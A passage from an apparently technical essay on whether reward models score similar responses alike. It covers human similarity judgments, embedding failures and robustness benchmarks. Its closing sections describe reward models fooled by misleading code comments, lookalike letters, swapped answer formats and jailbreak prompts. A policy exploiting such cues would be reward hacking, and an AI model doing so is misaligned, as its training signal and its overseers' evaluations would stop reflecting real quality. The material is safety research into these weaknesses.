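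The weak point is the assumption that goodness follows general similarity. Marjieh and colleagues also told people that the animal, fruit or vegetable in one picture had a certain enzyme, and asked how likely the one in a second picture was to have it. These answers correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals, but only 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Noise may explain part of the shortfall, but overall similarity can still be a poor guide to whether a particular property carries over.

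Most of the Lipschitz condition still applies despite these failures. Asymmetry matters little because the reward gap $|r(a)-r(b)|$ is the same in both directions, so the smaller of $d(a,b)$ and $d(b,a)$ sets the limit on that gap. Researchers can also ask how similar two items are *to each other*, a wording that Tversky expected to produce symmetric judgments.

The guarantee that rewriting two responses cannot reverse a large enough margin between their rewards still holds if the triangle inequality fails, because it uses only the distance between each response and its own rewrite. But chains of short comparisons cause a problem. A condition that keeps Jamaica's score close to Cuba's and Cuba's close to Russia's also keeps Jamaica's close to Russia's, even if people judge those two countries to be very different. With text, one answer might resemble a second in tone while the second resembles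 a third in content. Asking people to judge similarity in the same single respect throughout makes such chains less likely.

Context effects are another reason to ask raters a fixed question. A standard reward model scores each response without seeing the alternatives, so the distance that constrains its scores cannot depend on which alternatives a rater saw.

### Wording, meaning and value

Two texts can be similar in one respect and different in another. In these examples, the first text in each of the top two rows is correct.

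| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg a day" / "Take 50 mg a day" | near | far | far |
| "Do not take it with alcohol" / "Take it with alcohol" | near | far | far |
| "Stop if you get a rash" / "Should your skin break out, discontinue use" | far | near | near |
| Two valid proofs of one theorem by different routes | far | far | near |

Two answers can also be similar in meaning but differ in value. Adding an insult to a correct explanation doesn't change the facts it conveys, but most people would much rather receive the version without the insult. Value also depends on the prompt. If the right dose is 500 mg, both answers in the top row are wrong, and a rater might find them about equally bad.

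A reward is supposed to track value, so it seems natural to base distance on value, but this looks circular. If $r^*$ is the reward that people really have in mind, the value distance between two responses is $|r^*(a) - r^*(b)|$, and anyone who can calculate that already has what the reward model is meant to learn. The objection is correct if we have graded distances for every pair of responses. These distances determine the values of $r^*$ except for a shift and a reflection, so one further judgment, about which of two unequal responses is better, would reveal $r^*$ up to an additive constant.

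The best reply is that smoothness needs much less than this. People can judge two answers equally good without deciding how good either one is. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected similarity judgments and value judgments separately for the same actions. A single judgment of equality can also cover many cases. Deciding that the choice between British and American spelling never matters settles an unlimited number of pairs, whereas a preference label settles one.

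This reply is limited because "equally good" is still a value judgment, equivalent to a tie in a preference comparison. A smoothness condition built on it therefore extends the preference data and can't check them independently. It can also mislead if a developer assigns every such pair a distance of zero. If someone deletes a long answer one word at a time, people may find each version as good as the last until nothing is left, which would put the full answer at distance zero from the empty one. Giving each step a small positive distance avoids this, because the distances add up.

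### Stand-ins for human judges

A policy in training generates responses far faster than people can compare them, so developers need an automatic substitute for human similarity judgments. The crudest is edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The edit distance between "5 mg" and "50 mg" is only one, although the second dose is ten times the first. *PTEB* (2025), a test of text-embedding models, uses edit distance for a more suitable purpose, avoiding paraphrases that stay too close to the original wording.

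A text-embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the passages are. How well this matches human judgment depends on the model and the task. *SEFORA* (2026) compared automatic measures with annotators' scores for the similarity of teachers' feedback on student essays. Word-overlap measures correlated with the scores at less than 0.1, and several smaller embedding models at less than 0.3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a phrase before each text describing it as the content of an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph. The measure's results depended on context, as people's judgments did in Tversky's experiments. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people chose which of two pairs of descriptions was more similar in meaning,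 and cosines from the Ada embedding model fitted their choices best.

The ranking reversed in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, where word overlap with a reference solution correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 answers and embedding similarity at 0.32. This is weaker evidence about similarity than the comparison in *SEFORA*, because the graders were judging quality and could see the same reference solution, which favours word overlap.

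Averages like these can hide the cases that matter most for a reward model. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentences from a standard collection of human similarity ratings and produced a negated copy of each. Overall, the models' cosine similarities rose with the human ratings. But the models placed the sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about half the time for pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, and 23% of the time for pairs rated above 0.8. The human scale partly explains this, because a pair scores 0.2 just for sharing a topic. Nobody rated the negated sentences, and on that scale people might have given them fairly high scores too.

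Embedding models do no better with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on matching a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" to one of two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working safety check that compares an instruction with its rewrite and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, scored 0.96. If a developer used one minus the cosine as $d$, with $L = 2$, the two instructions' rewards could differ by at most 0.08 points, and the reward model could give the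 safe instruction no more than a 52% chance of being preferred over the unsafe one.

Frias also identifies why cosine similarity can place a reversed instruction closer to the original than a paraphrase. Cosines largely follow wording, and people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. When paraphrases and reversals changed the wording equally, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. Each condition had only ten pairs, but the results suggest that embeddings contain some information about meaning that plain cosine similarity captures poorly.

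A language model's ratings look more promising, because a prompt can specify which differences count. The ratings still need to be checked against people's, which is how *PTEB* chose its language-model judge. In *BenGER*, for example, the language-model judge gave less credit than human graders did to answers that overlapped heavily with the reference solution. Agreement between two automatic measures can't replace this check. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026) found a correlation of −0.04 between embedding similarity and a language model's closeness ratings for texts justifying Romanian bills, and without human ratings we can't tell which measure was at fault.

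### When people disagree

People also differ in their judgments of similarity. Marjieh and colleagues randomly split the ratings for each pair of pictures into two halves and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.89 for animals but only 0.59 for fruits. The inconsistency comes partly from carelessness and partly from real disagreement about what makes two pictures similar.

One way to represent real disagreement is a variant of multidimensional scaling called INDSCAL, which Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, mention as a tool for studying individual differences. Everybody shares one map, but each person $p$ gives its dimensions different weights:

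$$d_p(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_{pk}\,(a_k - b_k)^2}.$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the positions of the two items on dimension $k$, and $w_{pk}$ is how much that dimension matters to $p$. For a set of recipes, one dimension might run from meat to vegetables and another from quick to slow.

Averaging over people discards these weights. Suppose two dessert recipes differ only in that one uses gelatine and the other agar. If 95% of raters find them equally good, at distance 0, and the 5% who are vegetarian put them at distance 1, the average distance is 0.05. With $L = 2$, the rewards can then differ by at most 0.1 points, although one of the recipes is useless to the vegetarians. If the prompt mentions the diet, every rater can see the difference and the problem goes away, but many prompts won't mention it.

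The alternative is to satisfy everybody's condition at once by using the smallest distance that anyone reports. This is worse for the vegetarians, whose distance of 1 is now ignored. It also means that one careless rater who sees no difference between 5 mg and 50 mg could force the two to get the same reward. And the smallest distances can break the triangle inequality even if no individual's distances do. For example, one person might judge countries by geography and put Jamaica and Cuba 0.1 apart, while another judges by politics and puts Cuba and Russia 0.1 apart, with every other distance at 0.9 for both. The smallest distances are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which break the inequality as in Tversky's example. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which obey it, but neither person put any two countries 0.5 apart.

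Some disagreements about similarity have a right answer. A pharmacist who judges the two doses to be very different knows something that a lay rater doesn't, and averaging their judgments loses some of that knowledge. When people disagree because their tastes or needs differ, expertise doesn't settle whose judgment to use. Dwork and colleagues proposed that the similarity metric should be public and open to continual revision, and expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Such a body would also need a wider range of raters than earlier studies used, since Tversky's were Israeli students and those of Marjieh and colleagues were Americans recruited online.

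A cautious developer could record the spread of the ratings as well as their average, and require nearly equal rewards only when almost everyone, including the people a difference would affect, judges two responses equally good. Rewrites that change only spelling or layout would usually meet this condition, but the gelatine recipe would not.

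## Do human-like representations help a system learn human values?

Human similarity judgments can supply the distance $d$ in the Lipschitz condition. They can also shape the representation from which a system computes its reward, so that feedback about one item carries over to the items people find similar. Small experiments with written actions and robot movements suggest that this helps. Given the same amount of feedback, systems whose similarities more closely matched human judgments learned people's values better, and the gain was largest on new cases. Nobody appears to have tried this yet with a language reward model.

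### Comparing two similarity matrices

A model represents an item as a list of numbers, but people have no such list to compare it with. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, instead compares how similar the items are to each other in each system. A researcher picks a set of items, records how similar people find every pair, and records how similar the model's representations of each pair are, often using their cosine. This gives two square matrices with a row and a column for each item, and the correlation between them measures representational alignment. The method can compare very different systems. Sucholutsky and colleagues recount that neuroscientists used it early on to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people who saw the same pictures.

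Each matrix is symmetric, and every item is perfectly similar to itself, so only the entries above the diagonal matter. With four items, there are six. The table uses invented figures for four actions: stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver, paying for a coffee, and asking a police officer for directions.

| Pair | People (0–100) | Rank | Model (cosine) | Rank | Difference in rank |
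|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft / taxi | 80 | 6 | 0.55 | 5 | 1 |
| Coffee / directions | 50 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| Taxi / coffee | 30 | 4 | 0.62 | 6 | −2 |
| Theft / coffee | 20 | 3 | 0.48 | 4 | −1 |
| Taxi / directions | 15 | 2 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft / directions | 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | −2 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With $n = 6$ pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{120}{210} \approx 0.43.$$

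This model puts the taxi and the coffee closest together, as it might if it responded to the shared word "pay", while people put the two dishonest acts together.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the similarities, so it doesn't matter that one column goes up to 100 and the other to 1. Pearson's correlation also uses their sizes. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths tried both on 491 vision models, the Pearson version generally predicted the models' performance better. The sizes of people's ratings therefore seem to carry information, even though raters use the scale differently.

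### Why similarities should matter for learning values

Wynn and colleagues start from a learner that never changes its representation. It has a fixed table of similarities between actions, called a kernel, and it predicts the value of a new action from the values of old ones. In Gaussian process regression, a standard method of this kind, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ lists the values people gave to the old actions, $K$ holds the similarities among the old actions, and $K_*$ holds the similarities between the new action and the old ones. $K_*$ controls how much of the old feedback reaches the new action. $K^{-1}$ corrects for overlap, so that two near-identical old actions don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

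A learner like this is smooth by construction. If every action has similarity 1 to itself and we take $d(a,b) = 1 - k(a,b)$ as the distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le \|f\|\sqrt{2\,d(a,b)},$$

where $f$ is the learned value function and $\|f\|$ is a measure of how sharply it varies. This is the Hölder condition with exponent 1/2. A learner that uses people's similarities therefore satisfies a smoothness condition under the human metric, provided that the matrix of ratings is a valid kernel, which raw ratings don't guarantee.

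The effect of wrong similarities is easiest to see with two old actions and one new one. Suppose the new action has similarity $g$ to each of the old ones, and they have similarity $p$ to each other. The prediction simplifies to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{g\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1+p}.$$

Suppose values are measured from a neutral point of zero and the old actions score $-40$ and $-20$. If people's similarities are $g = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$, the prediction is $-24$. An agent with $g = 0.4$ and the correct $p$ predicts $-16$, an error of 8 points. If the agent instead has the correct $g$ but its $p$ is off by 0.2, the error is only 3.7 points when $p$ is too low and 2.8 when it is too high.

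In general, an error in $p$ does $g/(1+p)$ times as much damage as an equal error in $g$, where the $p in the ratio is the agent's own value. This ratio is below one whenever similarities lie between 0 and 1, so knowing how a new case relates to past cases matters more than knowing how the past cases relate to one another. Wynn and colleagues extend the result to any number of actions, still assuming that all old–new similarities are equal and that all old–old similarities are too.

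To connect this with correlation, they suppose that the human and agent matrices have the same average and the same spread $s$. The typical gap between matching entries is then $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is about $0.45s$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $1.1s$ at 0.4. They need to assume equal averages because lowering every similarity in one matrix by 0.2 would change the predictions without changing the correlation.

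The argument also defines error as the distance between the learner's prediction and the one it would have made with human similarities. It doesn't show that the predictions made with human similarities match human values. That depends on whether value follows overall similarity, which only an experiment can settle.

### An agent that learns the value of 50 actions

Wynn and colleagues took 50 scenarios from the Justice part of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and rewrote them as actions, such as collecting unemployment benefits after losing a job or demanding a promotion because you hate your current one. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value. Those assigned morality, for example, rated how ethical each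 action was.

The agent first learned from 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten of them, drawn at random, using Thompson sampling. This method usually picks the action with the highest predicted value but sometimes tries an uncertain one. The agent then received the action's average human score plus a little noise, and updated its predictions. A choice counted as bad if people had scored the action below 50. In a second phase, the agent chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

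The similarities came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, and four were versions of GPT prompted to rate each pair. Their correlations with the human similarity matrix ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest. The researchers ran the agent 100 times with each model's similarities and correlated alignment with the average human score of the agent's choices.

| Value | While learning | New actions, all similarities | New actions, old–old similarities | New actions, old–new similarities |
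|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
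| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like similarities chose better among new actions. The last two columns also fit the theory, since alignment on old–new pairs was the stronger predictor for all nine. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty was the exception because how hard an action is depends too much on the individual for an average to capture. These correlations are based on only 20 sets of similarities, no matter how many times the agent ran with each, so the smallest correlations are probably not worth interpreting.

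The counts of immoral choices are less consistent. Greater alignment was correlated with fewer immoral choices on new actions ($-0.69$) but with slightly more during learning ($+0.14$), and compassion, integrity and loyalty showed the same reversal. The researchers found that the better-aligned agents chose more actions scored just under 50 and far fewer scored near 0. A cutoff at 50 treats a slightly rude act and a cruel one alike, so the average score is the better measure here.

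In a separate run, the agent used the human similarities themselves and made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 while learning, compared with 594 when it used similarities based only on the length of each description. On new actions, the counts were 18 and 438. This is a weak comparison, because nobody would expect text length to predict morality. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the length-based agent made 31 bad choices during learning and the human-like agent made 72. This suggests that human similarities help with human values in particular rather than with learning in general. The help also varied between values. On new actions, the human-like agent made 3 bad choices for fairness and 410 for compassion.

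The researchers then moved each language model's similarities step by step towards the human ones while keeping everything else fixed, and performance rose for every model. This is better evidence that the similarities cause the improvement.

They also let nine chatbots play the game directly, by reading the past actions and rewards as text. The worst averaged 2.9 immoral choices per run, and most averaged less than one. Alignment still correlated with the average score, but only at 0.1. A model that has already learned a lot about human morality in training has little room to improve on a task this easy.

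The design leaves out most of what makes a reward model fail. The agent's similarities are fixed, whereas training a reward model usually changes its representation, so similarities measured before training may not describe the finished model. The actions are few and ordinary, and no policy searches for strange ones. Most importantly, the agent receives people's actual scores while it learns. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a low score and corrects its estimate. A policy trained against a reward model gets no such correction, because its feedback is the reward model's own faulty score.

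The second phase is the closest to real optimisation because the agent must rely on its own predictions. Choosing the best of ten unseen actions is at most as selective as best-of-10 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 1.4. Gao and colleagues took best-of-$n$ sampling to a KL divergence of about 10. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about learning and generalisation but almost none about reward hacking.

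### Teaching a robot what matters before what is good

A reward model trained on preference labels has to learn which features of a response matter and, at the same time, how much each one counts. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates these two tasks. In its example, a robot carries a mug of coffee. One day its owner wants it to stay close to the table, in case it drops a favourite mug, and another day wants it well above it. The preference changes, but height above the table matters on both days.

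To find such features, they showed people three robot trajectories and asked which two were most similar. Each answer gives a similar pair, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and an odd one out, $N$. A neural network $\phi$ maps each trajectory to a short list of numbers, and training minimises

$$\sum \Big[\max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + m,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_2,N) + m,\,0\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin. Suppose $m = 1$, the similar pair is at distance 1, and $N$ is at distance 1.5 from $P_1$ and 3 from $P_2$. The first term is 0.5, so training pushes $P_1$ and $N$ further apart and pulls the similar pair together. The second term is zero, because $N$ is already far enough from $P_2$. A second network then learns a reward from preference pairs, with the Bradley–Terry model, on top of the frozen representation.

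They compared this with four other ways of getting a representation:

- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input
- training on one simulated person's preferences
- training on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people
- a network with random weights

The methods that used human answers all got the same number of them. The two test environments were a small grid and a simulated robot arm with seven joints. Each of the arm's trajectories takes 2,037 numbers to describe, but only four features matter: the arm's distances from the table, the laptop and a person, and whether it holds the object upright.

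With 1,000 similarity answers, the method predicted the preferences of 20 new simulated users better than every alternative in both environments. With only 100, it was no better than random weights on the arm. Surprisingly, random weights often beat representations trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues think the preference-trained networks learned features that happened to correlate with reward in the training data, and that starting with this bias is worse than starting with random weights. If they are right, this matters for language reward models, which normally learn everything from preferences.

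The simulated users may make the method look better than it is, though, because they judged similarity by exactly the four features that made up their rewards. The simulations therefore didn't test what happens when similarity and value depend on different features. The study with real people is a fairer test. Ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm, considering only the table and the laptop. The resulting representation was twice as good as random weights at predicting the true features. It also gave more accurate rewards ($p = 0.025$), even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out ($p = 0.043$).

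The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Participants sometimes misjudged the three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, and some found it hard to decide when two trajectories matched in height but differed in distance from the laptop. The researchers had also told participants which two features to think about, and admit that this almost "engineered" the answers.

The method doesn't guarantee a smooth reward in the Lipschitz sense, because it doesn't limit how steeply the network on top can vary. Later work on robots has moved away from similarity questions. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) points out that earlier methods depended on hand-picked features or simple descriptions of the robot's state. It instead uses answers to preference questions to shape representations of camera images.

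### Partial alignment can be worse than none

Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted that the benefit of alignment would not rise steadily. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering triplet questions. If the student's own similarities would give the opposite answer a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, each answer conveys only

$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

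bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs grows as $1/C$. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the student needs more than eight times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. At 0.5 the answers are useless. Beyond that, things improve again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten come out reversed can simply flip them all. Learning from few examples should therefore be easiest at high or very low alignment and hardest in between.

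The results for the 491 vision models seemed to support this. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each model's alignment with people using 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most image classifiers get wrong, the five best-aligned models by Pearson correlation identified 60% correctly, the five nearest the average 10%, and the five worst-aligned 31%. The researchers found similar patterns for sketches, artistic renditions and learning new categories from a few examples. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in how well the models learned from a single example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

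The theory explains the upper half of this pattern better than the lower half. It puts the low point at 50% agreement, where the model's answers are unrelated to people's, so performance should recover below that only if a model systematically reverses human judgments. But the statistical test put the low point at the average alignment of the 491 models. Some of the recovery may also come from particular designs. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps for reasons unrelated to human similarity. It would therefore be rash to conclude that developers should leave a poorly aligned reward model alone. The results do show that a model with low alignment can perform well, and that a small improvement in alignment doesn't guarantee a better model.

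### Training on similarity judgments at scale

Training the same model to be more aligned can isolate the effect of alignment, which comparing existing models can't do because they differ in other ways too. The largest effort of this kind is in vision. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used THINGS, a data set in which people saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of its background and texture (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*).

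THINGS has millions of judgments but covers fewer than 2,000 objects. A large model trained on it directly memorises those pictures and loses other skills. The researchers therefore trained only a small adapter on top of a frozen model, and used this "teacher" to label millions of new triplets from a million other pictures. They then trained other models, the "students", on those labels. For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher's three similarities become probabilities through the softmax function,

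$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of $i$ and $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how decisive the choice is. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 with $\tau = 1$ give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The student learns to match all three, so it also learns how close the call was. A second term in the loss keeps its weights near their original values.

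In a new test with 473 people, the students agreed with the majority on 36% to 57% of triplets from broadly different categories before training. After training, they agreed on 66% to 69%, more often than one person agrees with the rest (62%). They also mostly improved at other tasks. Given one labelled picture per category, they classified new pictures better in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

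This is the strongest evidence that training on human similarity judgments can improve generalisation, because it compares each model with and without that training. But the tasks were about recognising objects, where human categories define the right answers. A cat and a fox are close because both are animals, regardless of which one a person would prefer as a pet. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their method ignores context and differences between people, and that copying human judgment copies its mistakes. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes up the problem of context.

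### What exists for language

No published language reward model appears to have been trained on people's similarity judgments. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that even small language models often agree with most people about which terms are similar. It suggests a related approach, using human similarity judgments in training, as vision researchers have done.

The closest existing reward model comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which adds a contrastive loss to the usual preference loss. One version treats two encodings of the same sentence as similar and encodings of different sentences as dissimilar. The added loss made later reinforcement learning more stable, but it does not use human judgments of which *different* responses are alike.

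Ordinary training already makes language models' representations somewhat more human-like. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models matched human similarity judgments better if they were trained to follow instructions, and tended to match better if they were larger or trained on more text. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly well with people's, but their patterns of similarity between sentences matched people's much less closely. A reward model could likewise score familiar responses sensibly and still generalise from them in ways people wouldn't.

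Fine-tuning can change these patterns even when the training includes no similarity questions. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that training on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses made the models' overall similarity structure more human-like. Training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely changed that structure.

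There is a good reason to think that representations matter for language reward models as they did for the agent with 50 actions. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that a reward model with a linear final layer can generalise through its hidden representations. If those representations stay fixed and the final weights start at zero, each training pair adds to the weights a multiple of $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, the winner's representation minus the loser's. After training, the reward of a new response $a$ is

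$$r(a) = \sum_i c_i\,\big[h(a)\cdot h(y_{w,i}) - h(a)\cdot h(y_{l,i})\big] + b_0,$$

with positive coefficients $c_i$ and a constant $b_0$. A response scores highly if its representation resembles those of past winners more than those of past losers, and the similarities that count are the model's own. If the model files a confident falsehood next to a confident truth, approval of one raises the score of the other.

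Something like this happens when developers train whole language models on values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how far each model moved towards 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If a model favoured a second value in 60% of conflicts before training and 80% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the similarity between values. The correlation was 0.05 when they measured similarity from the text describing each value, but reached 0.45 when they used the model's internal activations on examples of each value in use.

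This similarity is the model's, and Liu and colleagues did not ask people how alike the values were. Their result does show that a mismatch between the model's similarities and people's would cause trouble for a developer who trains a model on one value and expects a closely related one to follow. The developer would be relying on similarities that the written descriptions of the values hardly reveal.

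## Do reward models score harmless rewrites alike?

Reward models often give different scores to harmless rewrites, though how badly they fail depends on the rewrite. The most varied test is reWordBench, the source of the earlier example about ocean animals. Wu and colleagues built it by rewriting the items of RewardBench, the standard accuracy test, in 28 ways:

- Nine controlled rewrites apply a fixed template, such as adding spaces around every punctuation mark.
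- Ten naturalistic rewrites imitate everyday variation and noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and the mistakes of speech recognition.
- Nine rewrites target coding, mathematics or safety. One of them swaps the formats in which two solutions to a maths problem state their final answers.

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the leading models on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick the better one. They measured the drop in ranking accuracy, which is how much less often a model ranks the better response first after the rewrite. They preferred this to comparing raw scores because few rewrites are perfectly neutral. Quotation marks around an answer don't change its meaning but arguably make its style worse, so a slightly lower score could be right. But if both answers get quotation marks, their order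 should stay the same.

The table shows the accuracy of three models before and after eight of the rewrites. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and internlm2-20b-reward give scores, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B names the better response.

| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward 8B | internlm2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
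| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats (maths) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

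The maths result is the easiest to interpret. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading, so a model can score well from the format alone. Swapping the formats would have reduced such a model's accuracy to near zero. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that it judged most solutions by their content but roughly a fifth by their format. The internlm2 model's accuracy didn't fall.

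The code results are worse. A score far below 50% means a model is following a misleading cue. Eight of the ten models scored below 50% when the comments called the correct program bad and the faulty one good. When both programs had the same comment, most models' scores hardly changed. They could tell the programs apart, but misleading comments influenced them more than the bug did.

Paraphrasing matters most in practice because a policy can always reword a response without changing its meaning. It reduced the performance of all three models in the table more than typing errors did, which is odd because the paraphrases were fluent. The language model that wrote them may have removed differences in style that the reward models had relied on, or it may sometimes have changed the content.

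The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites, so a developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score may have chosen the wrong one.

Ranking accuracy understates the instability, because new mistakes and corrected ones cancel out. If accuracy goes from 90% to 88%, anything from 2% to 22% of the pairs may have changed order. The accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 70% to 91% when both programs had "# bad" after each line, even though the comment gives no information about which program is better.

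Rewriting both responses also hides any bonus the reward model gives for style alone. Suppose it adds two points to every answer in bold type. If both answers are in bold, their order stays the same and the test does not detect the bonus, but a policy trained on these rewards would soon write everything in bold. Wu and colleagues did find, however, that some rewrites that barely affected accuracy still changed the rewards drastically.

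### Are the rewrites really harmless?

Some of the 28 rewrites arguably do more than change the wording. Two encode the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, which tests code-breaking as much as consistency. In the published example of the two-place shift, the explanation wrongly gives the shift as 13 places. If the test items contain the same error, low scores on them are weak evidence that a reward model is inconsistent.

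Deleting a random word can reverse a sentence's meaning by removing a "not", and speech recognition turned "sharks" into "sharps" in one example. Wu and colleagues kept rewrites of these kinds only if an embedding model gave them a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. That is a weak safeguard, since the reversed drug instruction that Frias examined scored 0.96.

The safety rewrites add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. Refusing is still the better response, but the request has changed. With one of these prompts, Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B fell from 91% to 8%.

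Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that paraphrasing may accidentally change an answer's content. Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks, so such changes may explain part of the drop. They can't explain the results for lookalike letters, swapped answer formats or code comments, because those edits don't change the substance of the answers.

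Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt the benchmark with 23 rewrites, because the original was not yet public. They trained a reward model from Gemma-2-9B-IT in the standard way, and it scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the rewrites. The two averages cover different mixes of items, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that the problem extends beyond the ten original models.

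### Tests on more models

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models with five kinds of change to the prompt and five to the responses. Instead of counting changes of order, they measured confidence, the probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ that a model gives to the better response winning. If $\Delta_i$ is the confidence lost on pair $i$, their effect size is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}.$$

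An average loss of 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10, gives an effect size of 0.4. To check whether chance could produce such a result, they randomly flipped the signs of the $\Delta_i$ many times and counted how often the result was at least as large.

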